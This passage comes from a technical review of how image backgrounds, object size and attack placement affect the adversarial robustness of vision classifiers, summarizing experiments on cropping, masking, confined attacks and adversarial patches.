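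Measuring margins separately on the object and the background would be more direct, but the two regions usually differ greatly in size. If the smallest perturbation were spread evenly over the gull photograph and the boundary were flat, the $\sqrt{D/S}$ rule would give a margin of 7 times the full distance within the gull's square and 1.01 times within the background. An object margin well below 7 times the full distance would therefore be evidence that a network relies on the gull, even if the background margin were smaller still.

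## Experiments that crop the image or remove the background

Several researchers have removed the background instead of measuring the margin on the object and on the background separately. They crop the photograph to the object, or paint over everything else, and test whether this makes the network harder to fool, which it usually does. But cropping also enlarges the object and makes it easier to recognise, and it can disrupt a perturbation made for the whole photograph, so removing the background may explain only part of the improvement.

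### Cropping after the attack

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, perturbed whole ImageNet photographs, cropped each one to a hand-drawn box around the labelled object, and enlarged the crop to the network's input size. They tested three networks of the time and counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the five highest-scoring classes. For a one-step attack like FGSM, with an L-infinity budget of 5.3 steps out of 255, the accuracies were:

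| Network | Whole photograph, no attack | Whole photograph, attacked | Cropped after the attack | Attack made for the crop | That crop put back in the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4% | 8.6% | 52.3% | 15.0% | 59.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 87.4% | 17.9% | 61.3% | 22.9% | 69.4% |
| VGG | 85.4% | 12.4% | 48.7% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Cropping the perturbed photographs raised AlexNet's accuracy from 8.6% to 52.3%. A new perturbation made for the crop lowered it to 15.0%, so most of the gain came from using a perturbation on a picture it was not made for. The last column supports this, because accuracy rose again when Luo and colleagues put the perturbed crop back into its photograph, even though this restored the background clutter. They suggest that networks learn during training to recognise objects at many sizes and positions, but don't learn to do the same for perturbations, which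 lose much of their effect when moved or stretched.

Cropping still gave an advantage of 5 to 8 points against an attack made for the crop. Accuracy was also 2 to 6 points higher on the crops without any attack. Under a second attack, which kept the average pixel change small, the effect of cropping ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 3.

Luo and his co-authors hoped that a system could resist attacks by using a different crop from the one the attacker had planned for. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, defeated a similar defence that cropped and rescaled pictures at random. Their attack averages the gradient over many random crops, so that the perturbation works on most of them. A fixed crop is even easier to attack. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), cropping only selects pixels and rescaling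 is linear, so the attacker can compute gradients through both.

### Masking before training

A fairer test removes the background before the attack. In *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues removed it before training too. The idea came from MNIST, where rounding every pixel to black or white makes a classifier very robust, although similar rounding gives little protection on photographs. They suspected that rounding works on MNIST because it resets the background to black, and that blacking out the background of a photograph would have the same effect.

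The researchers cut out about 150,000 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as chairs, boats and cows, from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects. They shrank these pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, and the object filled about 56% of the picture. They also used 50,000 pictures of German traffic signs, in which a rough automatic method marked about 25% of the pixels as sign. They trained VGG-19 networks with and without masks and attacked them with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. The attacker could alter only the object's pixels in masked pictures.

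| Pictures and training | Clean accuracy, unmasked | Clean accuracy, masked | Robust accuracy, unmasked | Robust accuracy, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, ordinary | 79.5% | 81.6% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| COCO, adversarial | 61.5% | 72.9% | 30.8% | 53.6% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 98.0% | 98.0% | 18.7% | 38.4% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial | 89.5% | 91.2% | 55.3% | 64.6% |

Vaishnavi and colleagues thought the smaller number of inputs might explain the gains. They cited the theory of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, in which the L-infinity distance shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. By that rule, masks should multiply the distance by 1.3 on COCO and by 2 on the traffic signs. Masks did help more on the traffic signs after ordinary training, but they helped less after adversarial training, so the number of inputs can't be the whole explanation. The COCO networks with ordinary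 training also scored close to zero with or without masks, which could hide a real change.

### Boxes and cut-out objects

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, used ObjectNet, a set of household objects that crowd workers photographed in varied places and from varied angles. He took 1,130 photographs, ten from each of the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and gave ImageNet networks either the whole photograph or a hand-drawn box around the object. He enlarged or shrank both to 224 by 224 pixels. Under FGSM, the networks' top answer was correct for these shares of the photographs:

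| Network | Whole photograph, 2/255 | Box, 2/255 | Whole photograph, 8/255 | Box, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.53% | 3.27% | 0.09% | 1.06% |
| Inception-v3 | 3.18% | 9.03% | 1.42% | 4.87% |
| ResNet-152 | 2.39% | 10.62% | 1.15% | 6.64% |

For ResNet-152 at 2/255, this is a rise from 27 photographs to 120. Borji attributes this to whole photographs having more pixels that hardly matter to the answer but that the attacker can use. But the boxes also raised accuracy without an attack by 20 to 30 percentage points, and for bananas it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. They also helped against all 14 kinds of ordinary distortion he tried, including blur, noise and fog, so some of the benefit probably comes from the object being easier to recognise.

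ImageNet networks may also perform poorly on whole ObjectNet scenes because ImageNet photographs are less cluttered. To remove this mismatch, Borji trained and tested each network on the same kind of picture. He used 1,000 COCO photographs of the ten kinds of object that Vaishnavi and colleagues had used. He fine-tuned three ResNet-18 networks on 700 of them: one on whole photographs, one on photographs cropped to the object's bounding box, and one on objects cut out and placed on a dark background. On the other 300, their clean accuracies were 66.9%, 78% and 80.3%, respectively. The network for cut-out objects was the most robust under both FGSM and five-step PGD, and its advantage grew with the size of the perturbation. Deleting the part of the perturbation that fell on the background made it even more robust.

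He deleted perturbations in the same way on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using small convolutional networks trained either on the ordinary pictures or on objects surrounded by white noise. Robustness to FGSM improved substantially in every case. FGSM chooses the step for each pixel separately, so deleting the background part of the perturbation has the same effect as attacking only the object. The background stays in the picture, so this test measures how much robustness improves when the attacker cannot change it. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which describes an earlier version of the test, calls the improvement an upper bound because it assumes that a system can reliably find the object.

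### White backgrounds behind cats

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, changed only the background and kept the object at its original size. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are least robust on cats. The researchers sorted the test images of cats by how confident a network remained under attack and noticed that the most robust ones had pure white backgrounds. They then put a white background behind all 1,000 cats and attacked the same network again, using 20 steps of PGD and rescaling the network's scores to give the attack a clearer direction.

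| Answer | Original, no attack | White, no attack | Original, attacked | White, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 742 | 262 | 403 |
| Dog | 88 | 59 | 254 | 136 |
| Airplane | 18 | 39 | 34 | 76 |
| Any other class | 184 | 160 | 450 | 385 |

Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose by only 3.2 points. Attacks made the network mistake cats for dogs far less often, but for airplanes more than twice as often. White is therefore not a neutral background for this network, and it may count as evidence for some classes and against others.

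Tian and colleagues found a related result on MNIST after colouring the backgrounds so that some digits shared a colour and others did not. The colours had almost no effect on the accuracy of networks trained in the ordinary way. Adversarially trained networks, however, tended to confuse digits that shared a background colour when they were attacked.

### Changes that come with a crop or a mask

All of these manipulations remove clutter, and most of them change other things that could affect robustness:

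| Experiment | Object enlarged | Change in clean accuracy | Pixels the attacker can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, boxes | Yes | +2 to +6 points | The whole crop |
| COCO and traffic signs, masks | No | 0 to +11 points | The object |
| ObjectNet, boxes | Yes | +20 to +30 points | The whole crop |
| COCO, boxes | Yes | +11 points | The whole crop |
| CIFAR-10 cats, white background | No | +3 points | The whole picture |

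In Borji's COCO photographs, the box took up 32.7% of the frame and the object 58.1% of the box, so cropping to the box raised the object's share of the network's input from about 19% to 58%. For the mean-brightness rule, tripling the object's share at a fixed input size triples the distance to the boundary in both norms. Cropping therefore can't separate the benefit of a larger object from the benefit of removing its surroundings.

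Robust accuracy depends partly on clean accuracy, because a picture that the network already gets wrong counts as a failure under attack too. Without masks, the adversarially trained COCO networks of Vaishnavi and colleagues classified 61.5% of pictures correctly before the attack and 30.8% under it, so half of the correct answers survived. Masks raised clean accuracy to 72.9%. If half of those answers had survived as well, robust accuracy would have been 36.5%. It was actually 53.6%, so the rise in clean accuracy accounts for about 6 of the 23 percentage points gained in robust accuracy.

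For Tian and colleagues' cats, the same calculation accounts for only 12 of the 141 additional correct answers. Borji doesn't make this correction, but acknowledges the problem in a footnote and describes the three COCO networks as about equally accurate, although their clean accuracies differed by up to 13 points. The difference between the box network and the cut-out network was only about 7 of the 300 test pictures.

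The attacker could change only the object in masked images, so a masked network could do better simply because the attacker had lost nearly half of the COCO pixels, or three quarters of the traffic-sign pixels. Vaishnavi and colleagues didn't test masked networks against an attacker who could also change the black area, or unmasked networks against one limited to the object, so their results don't separate the effect of removing the background from the effect of restricting the attacker.

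### Why FGSM and five-step PGD are weak tests

FGSM uses only the gradient at the unperturbed image, so if the loss curves, the direction it gives may no longer be a good one by the end of the step. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, but with five steps it can change direction only a few times. The network that Tian and colleagues used had an accuracy on the original cat images of 41.9% under FGSM, 29.4% under ordinary PGD and 26.2% under their rescaled version of PGD.

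A weak attack can also distort comparisons. If the gradient is less useful for finding the decision boundary on cut-out objects than on whole photographs, FGSM will fail more often on the cut-outs even when the boundary is just as close. Athalye and colleagues describe a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network. Its inventors had tested it with only a single gradient step, but repeated steps, each using gradients summed over ten random versions of the network, reduced its accuracy to 0% at 8/255.

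Borji's networks had no adversarial training, so replacing FGSM with AutoAttack at one of the usual perturbation budgets would probably not help much. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack pushes nearly all networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, and used FGSM and PGD instead for this reason. An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation could still show a difference between the two versions of a picture.

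### Attacking the mask

Vaishnavi and colleagues and Borji computed or drew their masks before the attack, so the attacker could not change the masks. A working system would have to find the object in a picture that may already be perturbed. The attacker could then design the perturbation to corrupt the mask, for instance by making it leave out the gull's head or include a patch of sea. In 2015, Luo and colleagues used a saliency detector to choose some of their crops. They found that the detector still worked on perturbed photographs, but they had designed those perturbations to fool only the classifier.

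Segmentation networks, which outline objects, are easy to fool when an attacker targets them directly. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks on each picture at 8/255 and kept the most damaging result. On PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs with labelled pixels, normally trained networks fell from about 92% of pixels correct to 0%. Two designs trained entirely on perturbed pictures kept up to 48%, but less than 10% when background pixels were excluded. Halmosi and colleagues also found that small objects were often easier to attack, even when the network handled large ones robustly. A mask could therefore be least reliable for photographs like that of the gull.

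These figures may overstate how much attacks damage an unlabeled object mask, because a network that labels a cat's pixels "dog" still outlines the cat correctly. But *Robust SAM* (2025) reports that attacks also severely degrade the masks of the Segment Anything Model, a widely used network that outlines objects without naming them.

The final step in masking an image is to decide whether to keep or remove each pixel. This step has no useful gradient, so a masked classifier can look more robust than it is. Athalye and colleagues get around such steps by running the real system in the forward pass and using a smooth approximation to compute the gradient.

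More recent work has tested classifiers that find the object themselves. Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, trained a network to outline an object's parts and a small classifier to name the object from them. The combination was more accurate and more robust than a ResNet-50 on three datasets. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (2022) tested a similar system, ROCK, against AutoAttack and attacks aimed at its part masks. ROCK remained more robust than the ordinary networks. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) cautions that one step in ROCK blocks gradients, so its robustness may be overestimated, and that both systems had been tested only on small datasets. Both systems are also trained on part labels, which the ordinary networks are not, so the gains may not come from ignoring the background.

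### An experiment that would isolate the background

The white-background test comes closest to isolating the effect of the background. The network, the size of the cat and the attacker's access to the picture all stayed the same, the attack was fairly strong, and clean accuracy hardly changed. But Tian and colleagues tested only one class and one background colour, and they chose white because the most robust cat images already had white backgrounds. White also limits the attacker, who can only darken pure white pixels.

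Removing the background may affect other classes differently. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the backgrounds from 50 photographs of each ImageNet class, using masks from the Segment Anything Model. Accuracy without an attack fell for many classes but barely changed or rose for others. Each photograph accounts for two percentage points of its class's accuracy, so some of the most extreme changes are probably due to chance.

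A better experiment would use photographs from many classes, with hand-drawn masks of the objects, and keep every object at its original size and position. Each object would appear on its own background, on backgrounds from other photographs, and on several plain colours, including a mid-grey that the attacker can both brighten and darken. The researchers would keep only the objects that the network classifies correctly on every background. They would search for the smallest adversarial perturbation separately for each version, once allowing changes to the whole picture and once only to the object. They would repeat the test with networks trained on each kind of background, so that the results on plain grey are not just due to its unfamiliarity. They would then measure the effect of size separately by enlarging the objects on the same grey.

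If replacing the background with a plain one moved the decision boundary farther from the image even when the attacker could alter only the object, the original background must have been weakening the network's response to the object. If the boundary moved farther away only when the attacker could alter the whole image, the background would matter mainly as a place to put the perturbation.

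## Attacks confined to the object, the background or one spot

Restricting an attack to the object or the background, such as a gull or the sea around it, leaves the network and the original photograph the same as in an unrestricted attack. This avoids the side effects of cropping and masking, which can enlarge the object or make it easier to recognise. The results can still mislead, because the type of attack and the area of each region affect which region looks more vulnerable.

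### Why confining an attack can't shorten the distance

Confining an attack to part of an image cannot reduce the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction, because any perturbation of that part is also a perturbation of the whole image. Yet *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples* (Ozbulak, Peck et al., 2020) reports that confined attacks often produced adversarial examples with smaller perturbations than attacks on the whole image.

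They attacked ImageNet networks with a repeated version of FGSM that took steps of about 1/255 and had no limit on the total change. They confined it to a central square, an outer frame or scattered random pixels, and kept the pictures that also fooled a second network. With each region covering about 17% of the pixels, the mean norms were:

| Pixels attacked | L2, ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | L-infinity, ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | L2, AlexNet to ResNet-50 | L-infinity, AlexNet to ResNet-50 |
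|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 3.76 | 0.02 | 6.39 | 0.05 |
| Central square | 2.79 | 0.06 | 5.33 | 0.11 |
| Outer frame | 4.32 | 0.11 | 10.1 | 0.20 |
| Random pixels | 3.81 | 0.08 | 7.41 | 0.13 |

The lower L2 norms for the central square mean that the whole-picture attack missed smaller perturbations. When the square grew from 90×90 to 150×150 pixels, the mean L2 norm for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 rose from 2.79 to 4.65, even though any change that fits in the small square also fits in the large one.

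The attack is inefficient in L2 because it changes every pixel by the same amount, even pixels that barely affect the score. For example, a linear classifier might give a weight of 10 to each of the 10 object pixels in a 100-pixel picture, and a weight of 1 to each of the 90 background pixels. The score has to change by 10 to reach the boundary.

| Attack | Largest change to a pixel | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
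| Equal steps, whole picture | 0.053 | 0.53 |
| Equal steps, object only | 0.100 | 0.32 |
| Equal steps, background only | 0.111 | 1.05 |
| Smallest possible in L2, whole picture | 0.092 | 0.30 |

Confining the equal steps to the object lowers the perturbation's L2 norm and raises its L-infinity norm, as Ozbulak and colleagues found for the central square. The true L2 distance is 0.30, slightly less than the L2 distance of the best attack on the object alone.

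In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) confined an attack that minimises the L2 norm to the region that most supported the true label. As one would expect, the L2 norm of the perturbation rose considerably. The attack aimed at a chosen wrong label, so it had to raise that label's score as well as lower the true label's. In one picture, it weakened the evidence for "Japanese spaniel" at the dog's face and strengthened the evidence for "bullfrog" elsewhere.

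Certified defences come with a proof that no perturbation below a stated norm changes the classifier's answer. If the proof is sound, it already covers perturbations below that norm that are confined to one region, although Ozbulak and colleagues suggest that regional attacks could undermine even these defences. Their concern does apply to defences that researchers have tested only with attacks like the one in the first row of the tables.

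The averages also include only the pictures that still fooled the second network, 76% overall. If the attack failed more often on the frame than on the square, attacks on the frame probably need a larger change than the table shows.

### Equal limits on unequal areas

Suppose the object fills 10% of a photograph with 150,528 colour values, and the attacker may change each value by up to 4/255. An attack on the object can then reach an L2 norm of 1.9, and an attack on the background can reach 5.8. If the background attack succeeds more often, the reason may just be that it can change nine times as many values.

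The relative strength of an attack on the background and an attack on the object depends on the pixel weights and on how the perturbation is limited. For a linear classifier with equal weights within each region, and a background with nine times as many pixels as the object, the two attacks are equally strong under the same L-infinity limit when a background pixel has a ninth of the weight of an object pixel. Under the same L2 limit, they are equally strong when it has a third of the weight. If the attacker may change only one pixel, they are equally strong when the weights are the same.

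In the linear example above, the background is almost as easy to attack as the object in L-infinity (0.111 against 0.100), but attacking it requires more than three times the L2 norm. The same problem affects the measure in *Top-GAP* (2024), which subtracts FGSM's success rate on the background from its success rate on the object.

### Object pixels against background pixels

Dong, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack*, found that perturbing the background was less useful than perturbing the salient object, so they designed an attack that changes only the salient region. 이, a student who summarized the paper, writes that the researchers compared object and background parts of equal size, and that the confined attack still succeeded almost 100% of the time when it took many steps.

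According to the summary, they located the object with a class activation map, which marks the parts of the image that contribute most to the network's score for a class. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*, used a similar map and also found that perturbations inside the marked region were more effective. These results are partly circular, because a map that works picks out pixels the network is sensitive to, whether or not they belong to the object.

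A fairer comparison uses a mask that does not depend on the network. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, separated object from background with GrabCut, which uses colours and edges. Their attack could change only one pixel, by any amount, so the pixel budget was the same for both regions. Against a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 41.6% of pictures when the pixel had to be in the object, 18.2% when it had to be in the background and 43.4% when it could be anywhere.

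If these searches had found every vulnerable pixel on the same set of pictures, about 90% of the pictures with a vulnerable background pixel would also have had one on the object. An attacker who could already change the object would then have gained very little from being able to change the background too.

Many small changes to the background can affect a classifier much more than one large change. In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019), an attack on an Inception v3 network altered about 49% of the pixels, all outside the object's bounding box and each by a limited amount. For all nine photographs tested, the correct class dropped out of the network's top ten predictions. Nine photographs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an attacker does not always need to alter the object.

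Another approach is to let the attacker change the whole image and measure where the perturbation falls. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that, on 100 classes of ImageNet, L2 perturbations had 1.16 times as much total change in the foreground as in the background, which puts about 54% of the change on the object. If the objects filled 30% of the picture, the average object pixel would have changed 2.7 times as much as the average background pixel. When the attack used a measure of visual similarity instead of the L2 norm, the ratio of total foreground to background change fell from 1.16 to 1.06.

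### Allowing larger changes in the background

In *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker a larger budget in the background than on the object. They argue that people notice background changes less and can still recognise the object. In their example, a perturbation of 40/255 leaves some bears clear when it is applied behind them but makes them ambiguous when it is applied to the bears themselves. A large background budget therefore partly avoids the problem that Tramèr and colleagues identified, in which a perturbation is big enough to change the true label.

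Their attack is a version of PGD with separate limits for the foreground and background. In one setting the limits were 4/255 on the foreground and 20/255 on the background, and in another, L2 norms of 2 and 20. For the ImageNet photographs, they defined the foreground with a model that predicts where people look, so the foreground may leave out parts of the object or include other things.

The main test used ten ImageNet classes and a ResNet-34 adversarially trained against ordinary L2 perturbations of size 2. The attack, with L2 limits of 2 and 20, reduced the model's accuracy to below 10%. Training on the new attack instead raised robust accuracy by up to 40 percentage points. The test set had only 100 photographs, so each one accounts for one percentage point of accuracy.

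They also attacked randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. On small COCO pictures, attacking with limits of 4/255 and 20/255 reduced its accuracy from 71.4% to 9.6% at the lowest noise level.

The ResNet-34's failure shows that robustness to small perturbations does not extend to large background changes, but not that the background is especially vulnerable. The combined L2 norm can reach 20.1, ten times the size used in training, and an ordinary attack of that size could make all the same changes. Comparing the regions would also require the reverse test, with a limit of 20 on the foreground and 2 on the background.

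### Moving a patch across the picture

An adversarial patch is a small square that replaces the pixels beneath it, with no limit on how much they change. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) built PatchMap, a dataset of where images are vulnerable to such patches. They used ten existing patches, each designed to make networks classify an image as a certain object, and did not adapt them to the image or location. They pasted each patch at three sizes onto the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, moving its centre two pixels at a time, and recorded the prediction and confidence of an ordinary ResNet-50.

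Testing every combination would take about 19 billion predictions, and PatchMap's first version has just over 100 million. Kimhi and colleagues say they skipped positions where the patch would extend past the edge of the image, but this removes at most about two fifths of positions for any patch size. The published maps therefore seem to cover a small part of the possible combinations.

They report results for two patches, a plate and an electric guitar. The table shows the share of correctly classified pictures that the patch could make the network misclassify from at least one position, and the largest drop in confidence in the true class, averaged over pictures:

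| Patch side | Share of picture | Success at best position, plate | Success at best position, guitar | Confidence drop, plate | Confidence drop, guitar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 5.0% | 84% | 94% | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 25 pixels | 1.2% | 79% | 82% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 10 pixels | 0.2% | 69% | 71% | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Kimhi and colleagues describe the smallest patch as about 2% of the picture, but its 100 pixels are 0.2% of the image's 50,176. Shrinking the patch to a twenty-fifth of its area lowered the best-position success rate by only 15 to 23 points. With thousands of positions to try, an attacker can often find one where even a weak patch works.

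A typical position is much less effective. At random positions, the 50-pixel plate fooled ResNet-50 on 39% of pictures and the 25-pixel plate on 19%. When Kimhi and colleagues used a segmentation network to place each plate where it covered the most of the object, these figures rose to 46% and 21%. Across the five networks they tested, this placement raised the 50-pixel plate's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points over random placement.

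Covering the object therefore helps the attack, but is far less effective than using the best position for each picture. The segmentation network may explain part of the gap, since it was trained on only 20 kinds of object and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. In the example maps, most of the positions with the largest drop in confidence were on the object, but much of the object was not especially vulnerable. Confidence dropped more where the segmentation network gave a higher score for the presence of an object, and this pattern was clearest for small patches.

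A patch on the object also hides part of it. The 50-pixel patch would completely cover a 32-pixel gull, so even a plain grey patch could make the network fail. Pasting grey squares at the same positions would separate the effect of hiding the object from that of the patch's pattern. The 10-pixel patch hides only a tenth of the gull, so it gives better evidence about sensitivity.

None of these figures measures the distance to the decision boundary. A patch that changes the values beneath it by 0.3 on average has an L2 norm of 26 if it is 50×50 pixels and 5.2 if it is 10×10 pixels. Both exceed the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0.

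### Perturbations at the edge of the picture

When a convolutional filter extends past the edge of an image, the network has to fill in the missing values, which is called padding. Most networks pad with zeros, but some copy or mirror nearby pixels, or use pixels from the opposite edge. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with each kind of padding and averaged the successful perturbations over 1,000 test images.

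L2 perturbations were mostly in the centre of the picture. L-infinity perturbations were spread more evenly, except in the outermost pixels and those next to them. Two gradient-based attacks changed these pixels more than their surroundings, and an attack without gradients changed them less. With copied or mirrored padding, one of the L2 attacks also produced larger changes at the edge, probably because the network uses some edge pixels more than once, so changing them has a greater effect.

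Adversarial training removed most of the anomalies under L-infinity attacks. The pattern at the edge depends on the padding, the attack and the training, so it can't come from the photographs alone.

Gavrikov and Keuper also ran an experiment close to the missing comparison between a wider border and an enlarged object. They removed the padding and compensated by enlarging the pictures from 32 to 48 pixels a side. They either stretched the picture or had a generative model paint new surroundings, so the object filled 2.25 times as much of the stretched version. With adversarial training, the accuracies under a version of PGD were:

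| Version | No attack | L2 attack, 0.5 | L-infinity attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched | 47.8% | 40.3% | 31.5% |
| New surroundings | 40.6% | 32.6% | 29.0% |

The larger object had higher robust accuracy, but it was also easier to classify without an attack. Of the pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack, 84% of the stretched ones and 80% of the others were still classified correctly under the L2 attack. Under the L-infinity attack, the figures were 66% for the stretched pictures and 71% for the others. The larger object therefore gave no consistent benefit, whereas the mean-brightness rule predicts 2.25 times the distance in both norms. The test is rough, because the generative model also altered the original pixels and both networks were inaccurate. Without adversarial training, the printed results for the two versions are identical to the last digit,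 which suggests a copying error.

### Object, centring or architecture

The centre could be the most effective place to attack for three reasons. The object may be there, training on centred photographs may have made the network less sensitive to the edges, or the architecture may give edge pixels less influence. With zero padding and a 3 by 3 filter, for example, an interior pixel contributes to nine sums in the first layer and a corner pixel to only four.

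Ozbulak and colleagues' comparison of a square with a frame can't separate these explanations, because ImageNet objects are usually near the centre. Gavrikov and Keuper give the same warning about CIFAR-10. The one-pixel attacks and the example maps in PatchMap are more informative because they follow the object's outline in each picture. Both suggest that the object itself matters. Architecture clearly affects the outermost pixels, but the padding results give no reason to think it causes the whole difference between centre and frame.

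The evidence therefore favours the object as the main cause, and its effect looks like an effect of position because the photographs are centred on it. Photographs with the object near one edge would test this directly. If the most vulnerable spots stayed in the centre, the cause would have to be the training photographs or the architecture.

All these experiments move the perturbation and leave the object where it is, so they don't measure whether an image is closer to the decision boundary when the object is in a corner than in the middle of the frame.

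### Neither ignored nor dominant

Earlier theory and experiments suggested two opposite predictions. If networks ignore pixels that carry no label information, an attack on an uninformative background should need a large perturbation. If they rely on mean brightness, the background's share of an attack that changes every pixel equally should match its share of the picture, $(d-k)/d$, which is 90% when the object fills a tenth of the picture.

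In Ozbulak and colleagues' experiments, attacks on the thinnest frame required 1.3 to 1.9 times the L2 norm of attacks on the central square of similar area, depending on the pair of networks. This is evidence against the mean-brightness rule, which also implies that regions of equal area are equally easy to attack. So is the concentration of L2 perturbations in the centre on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks respond more strongly to some parts of an image than to others, and the object is usually one of the parts with a stronger response.

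The attack outside the bounding boxes showed that the classifiers also use the background. The results look more like those of the 49-square model with a threshold of 0.1, in which the object and the background were about equally easy to attack.

The prediction that networks ignore uninformative backgrounds has not been tested on photographs, because real backgrounds usually carry some information about the label. Kunhardt and colleagues' blended pictures would allow a test, because the digits were paired with photographs at random. An attacker confined to the pixels outside the digit's strokes could only change the uninformative photograph or try to draw traces of another digit on it.

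## Object size and vulnerability in ordinary photographs

The experiments with crops, masks and confined attacks all changed the picture or limited the attacker. Another approach is to leave the photographs as they are, rank them by object size, and see on which ones an attack succeeds most often. Liang and colleagues did something close to this with the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, and found that those with small, faintly textured objects were easier to attack. But object sizes were not assigned at random, so these photographs may also differ from the rest in class, contrast, or how well networks recognise them without an attack.

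### Area, texture and their combination

Liang and colleagues had noticed two patterns in the photographs that attacks did and did not fool. Among pictures of harps, those that resisted usually showed a larger harp. Among pictures of sturgeon, murky underwater shots were generally easier to attack than clear ones taken above water. They turned these patterns into three measures, the object area ratio (OAR), image texture intensity (ITI) and object texture intensity (OTI):

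$$\mathrm{OAR}(x) = \frac{\|m\|_1}{CHW}, \qquad \mathrm{ITI}(x) = \frac{\|f * x\|_1}{CHW}, \qquad \mathrm{OTI}(x) = \frac{\|m \odot (f * x)\|_1}{CHW}$$

$C$, $H$ and $W$ are the photograph's number of colour channels, height and width. The mask $m$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ sums absolute values. The Sobel operator $f$ subtracts the brightness on one side of a pixel from the brightness on the other, so its response is zero on a plain surface and large at an edge. A low value of any of the three measures is supposed to mean that the photograph is easy to attack.

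Two hypothetical greyscale pictures have 100 pixels each. In the first, a gull covers 10 pixels above choppy water, and the Sobel response averages 1.0 on both the gull and the water. In the second, a fire engine covers 50 pixels under a clear sky, and the response averages 0.8 on the engine and 0 in the sky.

| Picture | OAR | ITI | OTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull over choppy water | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
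| Fire engine under clear sky | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The fire engine should be easier to attack according to ITI, which includes the texture of the waves, but the gull should be easier to attack according to OAR and OTI. If fog lowered the response on the engine to 0.1, the engine's OTI would drop to 0.05, below the gull's, even though its area would stay the same.

For greyscale pictures, OTI is OAR multiplied by the average Sobel response on the object. It also depends on the object's outline, where the object meets the background. On a plain square with contrast $c$, only the outermost pixels have any response. The horizontal and vertical responses add up to $104c$ for a 7 by 7 square and $216c$ for a 14 by 14 one, so quadrupling the area only about doubles the OTI. For plain objects, OTI therefore grows with contrast times the square root of area, as does the L2 norm of the change needed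 to erase the object.

### Attacks on the lowest-ranked photographs

Liang and his co-authors used masks from a saliency detector to rank the photographs by OTI, then attacked the lowest 10%, 40% and 70%. They also attacked the whole set, which gives the success rate expected from choosing photographs at random. In the main test, they used six recent attacks to build perturbations on ResNet-50 or a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with an L-infinity budget of 10/255, and tried them on eight other networks.

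They also tested perturbations built on several surrogates at once, adversarially trained victims, and targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong label. The targeted attacks had a budget of 16/255. For the lowest 10% of photographs, the average gains in attack success rate over random choice were:

| Test | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|
| One surrogate | 13.39 |
| Several surrogates | 13.55 |
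| Adversarially trained victims | 12.24 |
| Targeted attacks | 6.79 |

These gains are for OTI, which combines area with texture. The researchers also ranked the photographs by each measure separately, for all twelve combinations of attack and surrogate. OTI gave the highest success rates every time, OAR generally came second and ITI third, and all three beat random choice. Choosing photographs by area alone therefore raises the success rate, but by less than the table shows for OTI.

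None of these tests measures the distance to the decision boundary, since a transferred perturbation can miss a boundary that is very close. Two query-based attacks come closest to measuring this distance. They use only the label the victim model returns and search for the smallest perturbation that changes it, one minimising the L-infinity norm and the other the L2 norm. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Liang and colleagues found that smaller perturbations were enough to change the label when OTI was low.

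This is better evidence about distance, but it is still loose. The plotted norms are about 0.2 in L-infinity and 10 in L2, whereas DeepFool's perturbations for GoogLeNet had an L2 norm of around 0.4. An attack that uses only labels stops far from the nearest crossing, and the gap might be larger for some kinds of photograph than for others.

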